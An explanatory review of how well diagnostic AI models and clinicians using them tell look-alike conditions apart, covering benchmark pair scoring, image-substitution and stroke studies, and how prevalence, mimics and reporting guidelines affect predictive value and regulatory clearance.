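Studies of abstention often assume that doctors handle a case the AI defers to them as well as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The cases came from 45 patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). These conditions can look alike, and a patient may have more than one.

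Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all the AI's predictions. For the rest, the program withheld any predictions it had marked as potentially harmful and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician.

In cases where the AI's prediction was potentially harmful, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the prediction. Withholding the prediction recovered some of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained failed to give a needed treatment more often than clinicians without AI. The increase was especially large among those who had not used AI in their practice.

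It is not clear why this happened. Some clinicians may have taken a lack of output from the AI as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Fatigue could also have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first.

The experiment also gave the AI an unrealistic advantage. Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to withhold every incorrect prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real detector would miss some incorrect predictions, and clinicians would see those with no warning.

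## Do language and vision-language models tell look-alike diagnoses apart?

Language and vision-language models do not reliably tell look-alike diagnoses apart. In a test built from intensive-care records, GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, gave the right answer for 68% of patients, but it was right about both patients in only 37% of look-alike pairs. Newer models make related mistakes with images. In a November 2026 test, three of them often reported signs of disease in photographs of harmless marks, and did so more often when they were also given an X-ray that suggested the disease.

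Most of the models in earlier sections learned a short list of diagnoses, so a mimic could be new to them. A language model trains on text that covers most diseases, so it has usually seen the mimic described. Testing it therefore means checking whether it uses the evidence that separates the two diagnoses in a particular patient.

### Pairs of similar patients

*SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a test built from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. A model received 448 facts about an intensive-care patient, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, and had to answer yes or no to whether the patient had a particular diagnosis. The test covered 200 diagnoses.

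To find look-alikes for a diagnosis k, the researchers first trained a conventional classifier to separate patients with k from patients without it. They took the 20 facts that the classifier relied on most, which form the set F_k. The distance between patients i and j is the average difference across those facts:

d_k(i, j) = (1/|F_k|) × Σ δ_f(i, j), summed over every fact f in F_k

For a number such as heart rate, δ_f is the difference between the two patients' values after rescaling them so that the lowest value in the data is 0 and the highest is 1. For a yes-or-no fact, δ_f is 0 if the patients match and 1 if they don't. Suppose two patients differ by 0.05 on each of 19 facts and have opposite results on one yes-or-no test. Their distance is (19 × 0.05 + 1)/20, or about 0.10. Two patients can therefore be close together even if they differ on the one result that would settle the diagnosis.

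The researchers then set the cut-off for "similar" at the 25th percentile of the distances between patients who both had the diagnosis. A patient without the diagnosis counts as a look-alike if their distance to some patient with it is below that value, so the two are more alike on these 20 facts than about three-quarters of the pairs who share the diagnosis. For each diagnosis, the researchers kept the closest pairs.

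A model gets a pair right only if it answers yes for the patient with the diagnosis and no for the other. A coin flip for each patient would get 25% of pairs right. A program that gave every patient the same answer would be correct for half of the patients but would get no pairs right.

| Model | Patients right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | 37% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical) | 60% | 33% |
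| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% | 30% |
| GLM-4.7 | 63% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% | 20% |
| Coin flips | 50% | 25% |

Part of GPT-4o's fall from 68% to 37% comes from requiring both answers in a pair to be right. If it had been right 68% of the time on each kind of patient, with independent errors, it would have got 0.68 × 0.68, or 46%, of the pairs right. The further drop to 37% suggests that it tended to give both patients in a pair the same answer.

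Llama was not simply guessing, even though it got both patients right in only 20% of pairs, which is below the coin-flip rate. If it was right about 58% of patients overall, it must have got exactly one patient right in about 75% of pairs and neither in about 4%. Getting exactly one right means giving both patients the same answer. When Llama gave them different answers, it was right about five times as often as it was wrong.

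By the same calculation, Mistral 7B got both patients right in 30% of pairs and both wrong in 32%. Its pair score is higher than Llama's only because it more often gave the two patients different answers, and those answers were no better than chance. A pair score is therefore hard to interpret without the share of pairs in which the model got both patients wrong.

These calculations assume that both columns describe the same patients, but some of the published figures are inconsistent with that. If GLM-4.7 was right about 63% of patients, it must have gotten at least 26% of pairs right, but its pair score is 23%.

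Yu and colleagues also paired patients who had the same diagnosis but very different measurements, to test whether a model recognises unusual presentations. GPT-4o answered yes for both patients in 30% of pairs. The figures for Mistral 7B are 28% of pairs right but only 16% of patients right, which is impossible if both figures cover the same patients.

A summary score in the paper has a related problem. Its formula uses the pair results, but the published values match the formula only if per-patient accuracy replaces those results. Yu and colleagues cite this score as evidence that medical training makes a model more consistent within pairs. When the score is calculated from the pair results, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B still ranks first, but the other medical model, MedReason-8B, drops below GPT-3.5.

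### What would a good score be?

The correct answers come from diagnosis codes the hospital recorded for the stay, but a missing code does not prove that the patient lacked the condition. In one published example of an error, a model answered yes to "disorders of mineral metabolism", citing low calcium and high phosphate. If the error was in the answer itself, the patient had abnormal mineral levels but no code for the disorder.

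The codes cover the whole stay, while the measurements cover only the first 24 hours in intensive care. A lung that collapsed on the fourth day would count as a diagnosis the model should have found on the first. Some conditions on the list, such as wear in the bones of the neck, would not show up in vital signs or blood tests.

Other questions may have been too easy, because the 448 facts include yes-or-no entries for some existing conditions, such as diabetes and chronic lung disease. One model's explanation for diagnosing cerebrovascular disease, which affects the brain's blood vessels, was that the record had an entry for it.

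Choosing pairs this way also makes the test harder, though the effect is difficult to measure. The distance uses the 20 facts that best separate patients with the diagnosis from those without it, so choosing patients who match on those facts removes much of the evidence that a model or a doctor could have used. The other 428 facts remain, but they were less informative to the classifier.

Doctors' accuracy on the same pairs would show how much evidence is left. Yu and colleagues recruited three physicians, who agreed that the 448 facts were enough for a reliable diagnosis. Their ratings of the facts' usefulness agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But the paper reports no diagnostic accuracy for the physicians, so 37% could be a poor result or close to the best possible.

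Some of the models' errors came from where they set the threshold for answering yes. GPT-4o recognised 52% of the patients who had the diagnosis in question and correctly cleared 85% of those who did not. Its AUROC, calculated from the confidence it reported, was about 0.83. Lowering its threshold slightly would have raised its sensitivity to 65%. GPT-4o apparently got more information from the measurements than its yes-or-no answers suggest.

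The instructions may also have hurt performance. They required the answer before the explanation, so a model that followed them answered before writing out any reasoning. Yu and colleagues sorted 128,904 errors by reading such explanations and attributed 34% to a failure to combine several clues, but an explanation written after the answer may not reflect how the model reached it.

All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models, which are much more capable in general, would perform.

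### Image pairs that confuse models but not radiologists

A model can know the diseases well and still misread an image. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) used another AI model to judge each step of GPT-5's reasoning. In cases that GPT-5 answered correctly, the paper attributes 63% of the faulty steps to misread images and 15% to wrong medical knowledge. In cases that it answered incorrectly, wrong knowledge played a part in 30% of the faulty steps.

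Overall accuracy on hard cases is also modest. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), GPT-5 gave a completely correct diagnosis in 31% of 679 radiology cases and 48% of 98 neurology cases. These scores don't show whether the wrong answers were diseases that resemble the correct one.

*MediConfusion* (Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues, 2024) applied pair scoring to 176 pairs of radiology images. The two images in a pair share a question and two possible answers, but the correct answer differs. Random guessing would again get 25% of pairs right. GPT-4o got 19%, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 30%, and three models built for medicine got between 1% and 6%. GPT-4o gave the same answer to both images in 75% of pairs.

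Sepehri and colleagues searched for pairs of images that one image model, BiomedCLIP, represents almost identically but another model represents quite differently. The two images in each pair look clearly different to a radiologist, so they are not mimics in the clinical sense. The test shows that a model can lose visible differences when it converts an image into numbers, which would be an even bigger problem for diseases that look alike.

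Choosing pairs this way also disadvantages models with image components similar to BiomedCLIP's, just as a test built from one model's errors disadvantages related models.

Comparing the two images directly seems to help. *DoubleTake* (2026) reports that such a method raised the share of pairs a Gemini 2.0 model got right from 30% to 44%. Its accuracy on individual images rose only from 62% to 64%, so it mainly improved by giving the same answer to both images less often. The starting figures are identical to those Sepehri and colleagues published for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but *DoubleTake* lists the model as Gemini 2.0 Pro, so some of the gain could come from a change of model. A clinic also has only one patient's scan to read, with no matching image to compare it with.

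### Brain tumours and their mimics

In *NeuroVLM-Bench*, models had to label brain scans as tumour, stroke, multiple sclerosis, normal or "other abnormalities". The last group consists of abscesses, cysts and other conditions that can look like a tumour.

The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.91 for tumours and 0.08 for the mimics. On the mimics, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.12 and the medical model MedGemma 1 4B scored 0.

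The gap is weaker evidence than it looks because F1 is a poor measure for such a small group. An F1 near 0.1 does not mean that the model missed nine in ten mimics. Only 257 of the 29,538 images were mimics, and the final test used a quarter of the collection, or about 64 mimics and 7,320 other images. If a model recognised half of the mimics and wrongly applied the label to 5% of the other images, it would have 32 correct uses of the label and 366 incorrect ones, for an F1 of 0.14.

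The tumour score is no more informative about mimics. The final test had about 3,000 tumour images, so a model that labelled every tumour correctly but called all 64 mimics tumours would still have an F1 of 0.99. A clinic would need to know the share of mimics that each model called tumours.

Some mimics are labelled as tumours. The tumour group includes 145 images of tuberculomas, which are lumps caused by tuberculosis, and 78 of granulomas, which are lumps of inflamed tissue. A model that correctly said these were not tumours would have lost marks. Together they make up 223 images, almost as many images as the group labelled as mimics.

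### Changing the image but not the question

Another test comes closer to a differential diagnosis. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 40 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* whose answers depended on an image. They kept the text the same but replaced each image with one that fitted a wrong answer, making that answer correct.

| Model | Original image | Replaced image |
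|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 48% |
| o3 | 77% | 53% |
| o4-mini | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 42% |

Gu and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that models had learned to associate particular images with particular answers. That may be partly true, since the questions are public and the models could have trained on them. On a larger set of 175 questions that doctors judged impossible to answer without the image, GPT-5 got 38% right with no image, compared with 20% expected by chance.

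But a score of 52% is well above chance, so GPT-5 must have used many of the new images. The new images may have been harder to read, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. The text may also still have favoured the original diagnosis, for example through the patient's age or history. In that case, a model that used all the evidence could reasonably have chosen it.

The results don't include the share of questions that a model got right with both images, but the two scores set limits on it. That share must be between 35% and 52% for GPT-5 and at most 37% for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's steady scores don't show that it is better at telling the diagnoses apart.

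### Suspected strokes

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-5 in Detecting and Localizing Acute Ischemic Stroke*, Gökçen, Kuşdoğan and colleagues (2026) used data from 220 real patients who had arrived at an emergency department in Turkey with sudden symptoms that suggested a stroke. Half had a stroke, and the rest had conditions such as a brief interruption of blood flow that left no lasting damage (38 patients), a headache disorder (21), a seizure (13) or an inner-ear or balance disorder (12).

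GPT-5 detected all 110 strokes. It also reported a stroke in 18 of the 110 controls, for a specificity of 84% (95% interval 76% to 89%). If it performed equally well on all 990 patients who met the study's criteria, 11% of whom had a stroke, it would produce about 144 false positives and 110 true positives.

The controls had stroke-like symptoms, but their scans did not necessarily resemble those of stroke patients. Before choosing the controls, Gökçen and colleagues excluded 62 patients with brain tumours, malformed blood vessels or similar conditions, because these could make scans harder to interpret. Those patients would have been the best test of whether GPT-5 can tell a stroke from its look-alikes on a scan.

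Gökçen and colleagues gave GPT-5 diffusion-weighted images, on which a fresh stroke appears bright. Old damage and image artefacts can appear bright too, so radiologists normally also check a second type of image, called an ADC map. The researchers deliberately left out the ADC maps to see how GPT-5 would read diffusion-weighted images alone.

GPT-5 often wrote as if it had the missing ADC map. In 14 of the 18 false positives, its report described "restricted diffusion", which can't be confirmed without that map. Only two of the 18 reports made the diagnosis conditional on seeing the map. Six commented on features such as bleeding or pressure on the brain, which these images can't show reliably.

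Few of the errors look like confusion with another acute disease. In 13 of the 18 cases, GPT-5 mistook an artefact or a normal bright area for a stroke, and in five it mistook old changes for new ones. The instruction not to analyse image quality may have contributed. The study sorts the errors by type, not by the patients' diagnoses, so it doesn't report specificity for each mimic.

Similar caution applies to the perfect sensitivity. Two doctors who knew the diagnoses picked the four slices on which each stroke was most visible, so GPT-5 never had to search a whole scan for a small stroke. For controls, the doctors picked slices at similar heights in the brain without looking for abnormalities.

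Providing the ADC map might not solve the problem. Gökçen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4o received both types of image but still reported a stroke in nearly every control, a specificity of 3.6%. The two studies used different patients and instructions, so comparing their results does not show how much GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o.

### The newest models

In *Trick-or-Treat*, Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested three much newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. They chose 40 conditions that can affect both the chest and the outside of the body. For each, they paired a real chest X-ray with two AI-generated photographs of the same imaginary person. One photograph shows a sign of the disease, such as chickenpox blisters, and the other shows a look-alike that does not support the diagnosis, such as ordinary acne.

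Each model described every photograph twice, once from the photograph alone and once with the X-ray as well. The table gives the share of photographs in which a model reported an important abnormality that wasn't there or missed one that was present.

| Model | False finding in look-alike photo: alone | With X-ray | Missed sign in disease photo: alone | With X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% | 10% | 2.5% |
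| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 45% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25% | 45% | 27.5% | 12.5% |

The X-ray helped when it belonged with the photograph and hurt when it didn't. Given only a photograph of acne, Claude Fable 5.1 reported no blisters. When it was also given an X-ray that could indicate chickenpox pneumonia, it reported blisters at the centre of many of the spots. GPT-6 Astra identified pale yellow nail polish from a photograph alone, but when given an X-ray showing fluid around the lungs as well, it described thickened, discoloured nails, a sign of a rare disease called yellow nail syndrome.

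The percentages are imprecise because each group had only 40 photographs. The increase in false findings was statistically significant for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 but not for Gemini 4 Argon.

Banerjee and colleagues do not score the photographs in pairs, but their figures allow an estimate. With the X-ray, GPT-6 Astra described 39 of the 40 disease photographs and 17 of the 40 look-alikes without an important error, so it must have described both photographs without one for 16 or 17 of the 40 conditions. Without the X-ray, it did so for between 18 and 24. The X-ray made GPT-6 Astra better at recognising signs of disease, but no better, and possibly worse, at telling them from look-alikes.

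It is reasonable for the X-ray to have some influence on how the photograph is read. A doctor who suspects chickenpox pneumonia has good reason to expect blisters, and might read an unclear spot as one. The instructions also stated that both images came from the same patient and included a question about what they might suggest together. But a separate question covered what was visible in the photograph, and an X-ray doesn't justify describing nail polish as a diseased nail. A false description is harder for a doctor to catch than a doubtful diagnosis, because it looks like independent evidence.

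The task differs from telling mimics apart. Banerjee and colleagues scored only the descriptions of the photographs, not the diagnoses, because many mismatched pairs could fit more than one diagnosis. Most of the look-alikes were harmless features, so the test does not show whether the models would confuse two serious diseases. A patient can also have both findings at once, such as pneumonia and acne. A direct test would give a model all the evidence about one patient and ask which of two similar diseases the evidence supports.

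Doctors reviewed all the photographs, but they could still contain artefacts that affect a model and that a person would not notice. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged the descriptions. The study did not test doctors, so it is unclear how often a person who had just seen the X-ray would make the same mistakes.

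## What do test results on look-alikes mean for use in a clinic?

At a clinic where 5% of patients have ALS, a positive result from the Mayo Clinic's nerve-signal model could be right 26% of the time or 9%, depending on what the other patients have. Whether either rate is good enough depends on who takes the test, how harmful each kind of error is, and whether a more reliable test follows.

### From specificity to positive predictive value

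Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are correct, depends on P, the share of patients with the target disease:

PPV = (sensitivity × P) / [sensitivity × P + (1 − specificity) × (1 − P)]

Suppose 1,000 patients take the nerve test and 50 of them have ALS. The table uses the sensitivities and specificities that Martinez-Thompson and colleagues measured. It assumes that the other 950 patients all resemble either the study's controls, whose nerve and muscle tests were normal, or its patients with peripheral neuropathy.

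| Threshold | The other 950 patients | ALS cases caught | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | No abnormality | 45 | 128 | 26% |
| 0.12 | Peripheral neuropathy | 45 | 451 | 9% |
| 0.5 | No abnormality | 37 | 30 | 55% |
| 0.5 | Peripheral neuropathy | 37 | 135 | 21% |

The two values at each threshold are the ends of a range, and a real clinic falls between them because it sees a mixture of patients. Weighting each group's specificity by its share of patients would show where in the range that clinic falls. The PPV would be about 8% in a clinic full of people with inclusion body myositis, but the disease is too rare for such a clinic to exist.

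Martinez-Thompson and colleagues report a precision (another name for PPV) of 87% at the lower threshold. It was this high because half of the people in their test had ALS. If only 5% had ALS and the controls stayed the same, it would be 26%. Replacing those controls with neuropathy patients would lower it further, to 9%.

The chance of ALS after a negative result depends much less on the mimic. At the lower threshold, 0.6% of patients with a negative result would have ALS if those without ALS had no abnormality, and 0.9% if they had neuropathy.

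### Specificity can change along with prevalence

These calculations change the share of patients with ALS but keep each group's specificity fixed, whereas in practice the two often change together. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, analysed 6,909 studies of medical tests, excluding case-control studies. They sorted the studies within each meta-analysis into quarters by how common the target disease was. In the top quarter, the odds of correctly clearing someone without the disease were 0.47 times those in the bottom quarter, while the odds of detecting a case were 1.47 times as high.

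If a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 80% where the disease is least common, those ratios imply a sensitivity of about 85% and a specificity of about 65% where it is most common. If 40% of patients there had the disease, the PPV would be 62%, not the 73% calculated from the original figures.

Mimics could explain part of this pattern, because specialist clinics see both more of the target disease and more patients who resemble it. Murad and colleagues emphasize severity more, and also mention errors in the reference standard. They could not separate these explanations, partly because only 14 of the 92 reviews that supplied the data had discussed spectrum effects. They advise clinicians to compare how common a disease is in their own practice with how common it was in the study. If the difference is large, the patients may differ in other ways too.

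### Screening, triage and second opinions

A model's intended use determines which mimics matter most. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that screening, triage and differential diagnosis each need their own population, threshold and way of weighing errors. The table applies the ALS model to three invented settings, all at a threshold of 0.12. In these settings, everyone without ALS has either neuropathy or no abnormality.

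| Use | Patients with ALS | Neuropathy among the others | PPV | ALS among negative results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening the public | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 0.06% | 1 in 91,000 |
| Triage of people with weakness | 5% | 50% | 14% | 1 in 141 |
| Specialist's second opinion | 40% | 100% | 56% | 1 in 9 |

In screening, 93% of the false positives would come from people with no abnormality, because there are so many of them. Improving the model's performance on neuropathy would hardly reduce the total. Developers of a screening tool should worry more about its specificity in healthy people, which they would learn little about from a test made up only of mimics.

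Neuropathy accounts for 78% of the false positives in triage. Common look-alike conditions matter most in this setting, including ones a specialist could easily rule out.

PPV is highest in the specialist's clinic, even though the patients there are the hardest to tell apart, because 40% of them have ALS. A positive result raises the probability of ALS only from 40% to 56%, since it is just 1.9 times as likely in ALS as in neuropathy. The specialist may gain even less, because the model uses recordings that the specialist would also examine, so its result is not independent evidence.

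### Weighing the two kinds of error

Mistaking neuropathy for ALS is a dangerous false positive. Patients with ALS survive an average of two to five years after their first symptoms. ALS has no cure, but some neuropathies are treatable. A patient with a treatable neuropathy could receive a devastating prognosis and lose time in which treatment might have prevented further nerve damage.

With tuberculosis and pneumonia, a false negative can be worse than a false positive, because a patient with TB who is treated for ordinary pneumonia may stay ill and infect other people. This is a good reason to choose a low threshold, but a threshold can be too low to be useful. At the threshold researchers chose for the chest X-ray model CheXficient, nearly every patient with TB or pneumonia in the Vietnamese collection got a positive result, which would not help a doctor choose between the two.

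Net benefit puts both errors on one scale. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, a tool for appraising studies of prediction models, give it as one example of an appropriate measure. For a group of patients, it can be written as:

net benefit = true positives − w × false positives

Here w is the harm of one false positive relative to the benefit of catching one case. Suppose catching one case of ALS is worth 20 false positives, so w is 1/20. For the 1,000 patients in the first example, if everyone without ALS had no abnormality, the net benefit would be 38.9 at a threshold of 0.12 and 35.3 at 0.5. If everyone without ALS had neuropathy, it would be 22.7 at 0.12 and 30.0 at 0.5.

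The lower threshold is therefore better in one case and the higher threshold in the other, even though the model and the value placed on each error are the same. A company that chose its threshold using only people with normal results could easily choose the wrong one for a neuropathy clinic.

### What the research guidelines ask

Under STARD, a reporting guideline for all kinds of diagnostic tests, researchers should disclose the "distribution of alternative diagnoses in those without the target condition", according to EQUATOR Network's *21a. Participants with and without the target condition*.

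The example that accompanies this request, from a study of exercise tests for coronary artery disease, is less demanding. It gives the number of diseased vessels in each of the 170 patients who had the disease. The other 52 men had symptoms but normal arteries or no significant narrowing. The example does not include the cause of their symptoms, so researchers could follow it without listing any alternative diagnoses.

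STARD-AI, Sounderajah and colleagues' version of STARD for AI, retains the item on alternative diagnoses. It also includes an item on whether the data reflect the distribution of the target condition expected in the intended population, but that item does not cover diseases that resemble the target condition. Another item covers details of any error analysis, but only "if undertaken". In one completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, for a model that analyses sound, the space beside that item is blank.

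PROBAST+AI, a tool that helps reviewers judge whether to trust a study, has 34 questions, including "Did the inclusions and exclusions of study participants result in a representative dataset?" Reviewers also use it to assess whether the participants match the use they have in mind for the model. A reviewer who knows the relevant look-alike conditions could mark down a study for leaving them out, but none of the 34 questions mentions alternative diagnoses.

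The *QUADAS-2 Evaluation Form* addresses design more directly, asking "Was a case–control design avoided?" and whether the study avoided inappropriate exclusions. The first question does not distinguish a study that recruits 50 patients with each mimic from one that recruits healthy volunteers. The second should catch studies such as the GPT-5 stroke test, which left out patients with brain tumours and malformed blood vessels. A study of consecutive patients can satisfy both questions while reporting only a pooled specificity.

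A newer version, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers begin by describing the ideal trial for their question, then judge each accuracy estimate separately. This could help with mimics, since a reviewer could trust a study's sensitivity but not its specificity, or accept its result for one comparison group but not for another.

Reviewers have criticised diagnostic studies for their choice of controls. *Meta-Analytic Modeling to Define Decision Thresholds for Cerebrospinal Fluid Heparin-Binding Protein* covers 12 studies of a spinal-fluid test for brain infections acquired during medical care. It rates six of them as having a high risk of bias, mainly because they recruited cases and controls separately.

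### What a cleared device was tested on

Regulators decide whether a company may sell a device for a stated use. The European Union's AI Act requires test data for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to be sufficiently representative for each system's intended purpose. In principle, representative data for a heart clinic would include patients with the mimics commonly seen there. But data can be representative overall and still include too few patients with a rare mimic to measure the device's specificity among them.

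The FDA cleared EchoGo Amyloidosis, Ultromics's ultrasound model, in November 2024. It did so by finding the device "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) K240860*. The FDA's category for the device covers tools that clinicians use alongside other patient information and that do not direct treatment on their own.

Innolitics' *AI/ML, Software as a Medical Device, Real-World Evidence* summarises the test behind the clearance, a retrospective case-control study of 415 patients with amyloidosis and 749 controls at 15 sites. Both groups were at least 65 years old and had heart failure, so the controls were ill too. But high blood pressure, a narrowed valve or a past heart attack can all cause heart failure, and these may not be equally easy to tell from amyloidosis.

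The larger study that Ultromics and its collaborators published used different controls. The table compares the results, with 5% of patients assumed to have amyloidosis in every row.

| Controls | Sensitivity | Specificity | False positives per 1,000 patients | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All controls in the published study | 85% | 93% | 67 | 39% |
| Adults 65 and over with heart failure (FDA submission) | 84.5% | 89.7% | 98 | 30% |
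| Patients referred for a bone scan | 77% | 86% | 133 | 22% |

The last row shows what happens when the patients change but the disease stays equally common. Of the patients referred for a bone scan, 23% actually had amyloidosis, which gives a PPV of about 62%. About 7% of patients with a negative result would have had the disease.

The FDA submission also compared amyloidosis cases with "phenotypically similar controls", meaning patients who resembled them. MedPath's *Ultromics obtains breakthrough device FDA clearance for its cardiac amyloidosis screening* gives a sensitivity of 83.4% and a specificity of 90.6% for this comparison. These figures are very close to those in the published study for patients matched on age, sex and wall thickness, so "similar" may mean only that the patients were matched on those traits. Equally thick hearts can still be easy to tell apart in other ways, so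 the specificity may not rule out extra false positives from mimics.

In its clearance letter, the FDA reminds the company that labelling must be "truthful and not misleading". Every specificity in the table could be accurate for the control group it was measured on. A hospital therefore has to determine which control group its patients resemble and, if possible, get the results for each diagnosis.

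Us2.ca, a second amyloidosis device, has a narrower intended use. It is for adults whose heart wall is at least 12 mm thick, according to Innolitics. Patients with normal hearts fall outside that use, so including them as controls would make its specificity less relevant. The Duke and Osaka study suited this device because every control had a thick heart wall. Us2.ca's specificity in that study was slightly lower than EchoGo's in the FDA submission, but the devices were tested on different patients, so this doesn't show that EchoGo is better.

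### Results from patients as they arrive

The best evidence for a clinic would come from a prospective study that enrols consecutive patients, confirms every diagnosis and reports the results for each one. Baydili and colleagues also call for testing on representative consecutive patients, followed by studies of whether the model improves care.

The field trial of the leishmaniasis app came close to this, but more than a third of the lesions never received a final diagnosis. If those lesions were harder to diagnose than the rest, the published results may be too favourable.

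Prospective screening can also measure PPV directly, without any assumption about the controls. The Us2.ai screening study did this for newly evaluated patients. The final diagnoses of the flagged patients who didn't have amyloidosis would show which mimics caused the false positives. But a study of flagged patients alone can't measure sensitivity, because that requires giving the reference test to some patients with negative results too.

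### Does a confirmatory test make false positives harmless?

There is a reasonable case for tolerating false positives. The cleared amyloidosis devices are supposed to supplement a doctor's judgement, and nobody should start treatment because of an ultrasound score alone. A patient with a false positive has another test, which comes back negative, while a patient whose disease is missed may get no further test.

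The argument is strongest when everyone would have had the further test anyway. Suppose a clinic normally sends all 1,000 patients in the ALS example for more tests. Using the model to choose among them would reduce that number to 497, even if everyone without ALS had neuropathy, but it would miss about five cases of ALS. For this clinic, a specificity of 52.5% could save a lot of work. If the clinic would otherwise have tested only a few patients, the same model would add hundreds of tests.

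A confirmatory test also makes errors. *Threshold tracking transcranial magnetic stimulation and neurofilament light chain as diagnostic aids* reports a sensitivity of 84.9% and a specificity of 83.5% for testing only a protein that damaged nerve cells release, in 97 patients with ALS and 53 without it.

Suppose the clinic gave this test to everyone whom the ALS model flagged, and that the two tests made unrelated errors.

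| The other 950 patients | People who need the second test | ALS cases left | False positives left | PPV after both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abnormality | 173 | 38 | 21 | 65% |
| Peripheral neuropathy | 497 | 38 | 75 | 34% |

The second test removes most of the false positives, but two-thirds of the remaining positives in the neuropathy group are wrong. Together the tests miss about 12 of the 50 ALS cases, compared with five for the model alone. The real result could be worse, because nerves damaged by neuropathy can release the same protein. Patients the model wrongly flags might then be more likely to get a false positive on the second test too.

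Adding a magnetic stimulation test of the brain raised the specificity to 93.8%. However, the researchers chose how to combine the two measurements using the same patients they reported the result for, so the specificity may be lower in new patients.

How much a false positive matters also depends on the confirmatory test. If 5% of patients had amyloidosis, EchoGo, at the accuracy reported to FDA, would flag about 98 people without the disease for further tests for every 42 with it. That may be acceptable if the next step is a bone scan and blood tests and the hospital has enough scanner time. It is harder to justify if many of the 98 go on to have a heart biopsy, which carries a small risk of serious injury.

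Doctors may let a positive result influence their choice of treatment, rather than using it only as a reason for another test. In the experiment on patients with respiratory failure, clinicians chose the right treatment less often when they saw a potentially harmful AI prediction.

A confirmatory test can't help patients whose negative result ends the investigation. Martinez-Thompson and colleagues looked at 13 patients whose ALS had begun with trouble speaking or swallowing and who had no limb weakness at their first nerve test. The model identified eight of them (62%) as likely to have ALS at that visit, though with so few patients the 95% interval runs from 32% to 86%. Early diagnosis is difficult in these patients, and a reassuring score could delay the tests that would find the disease.
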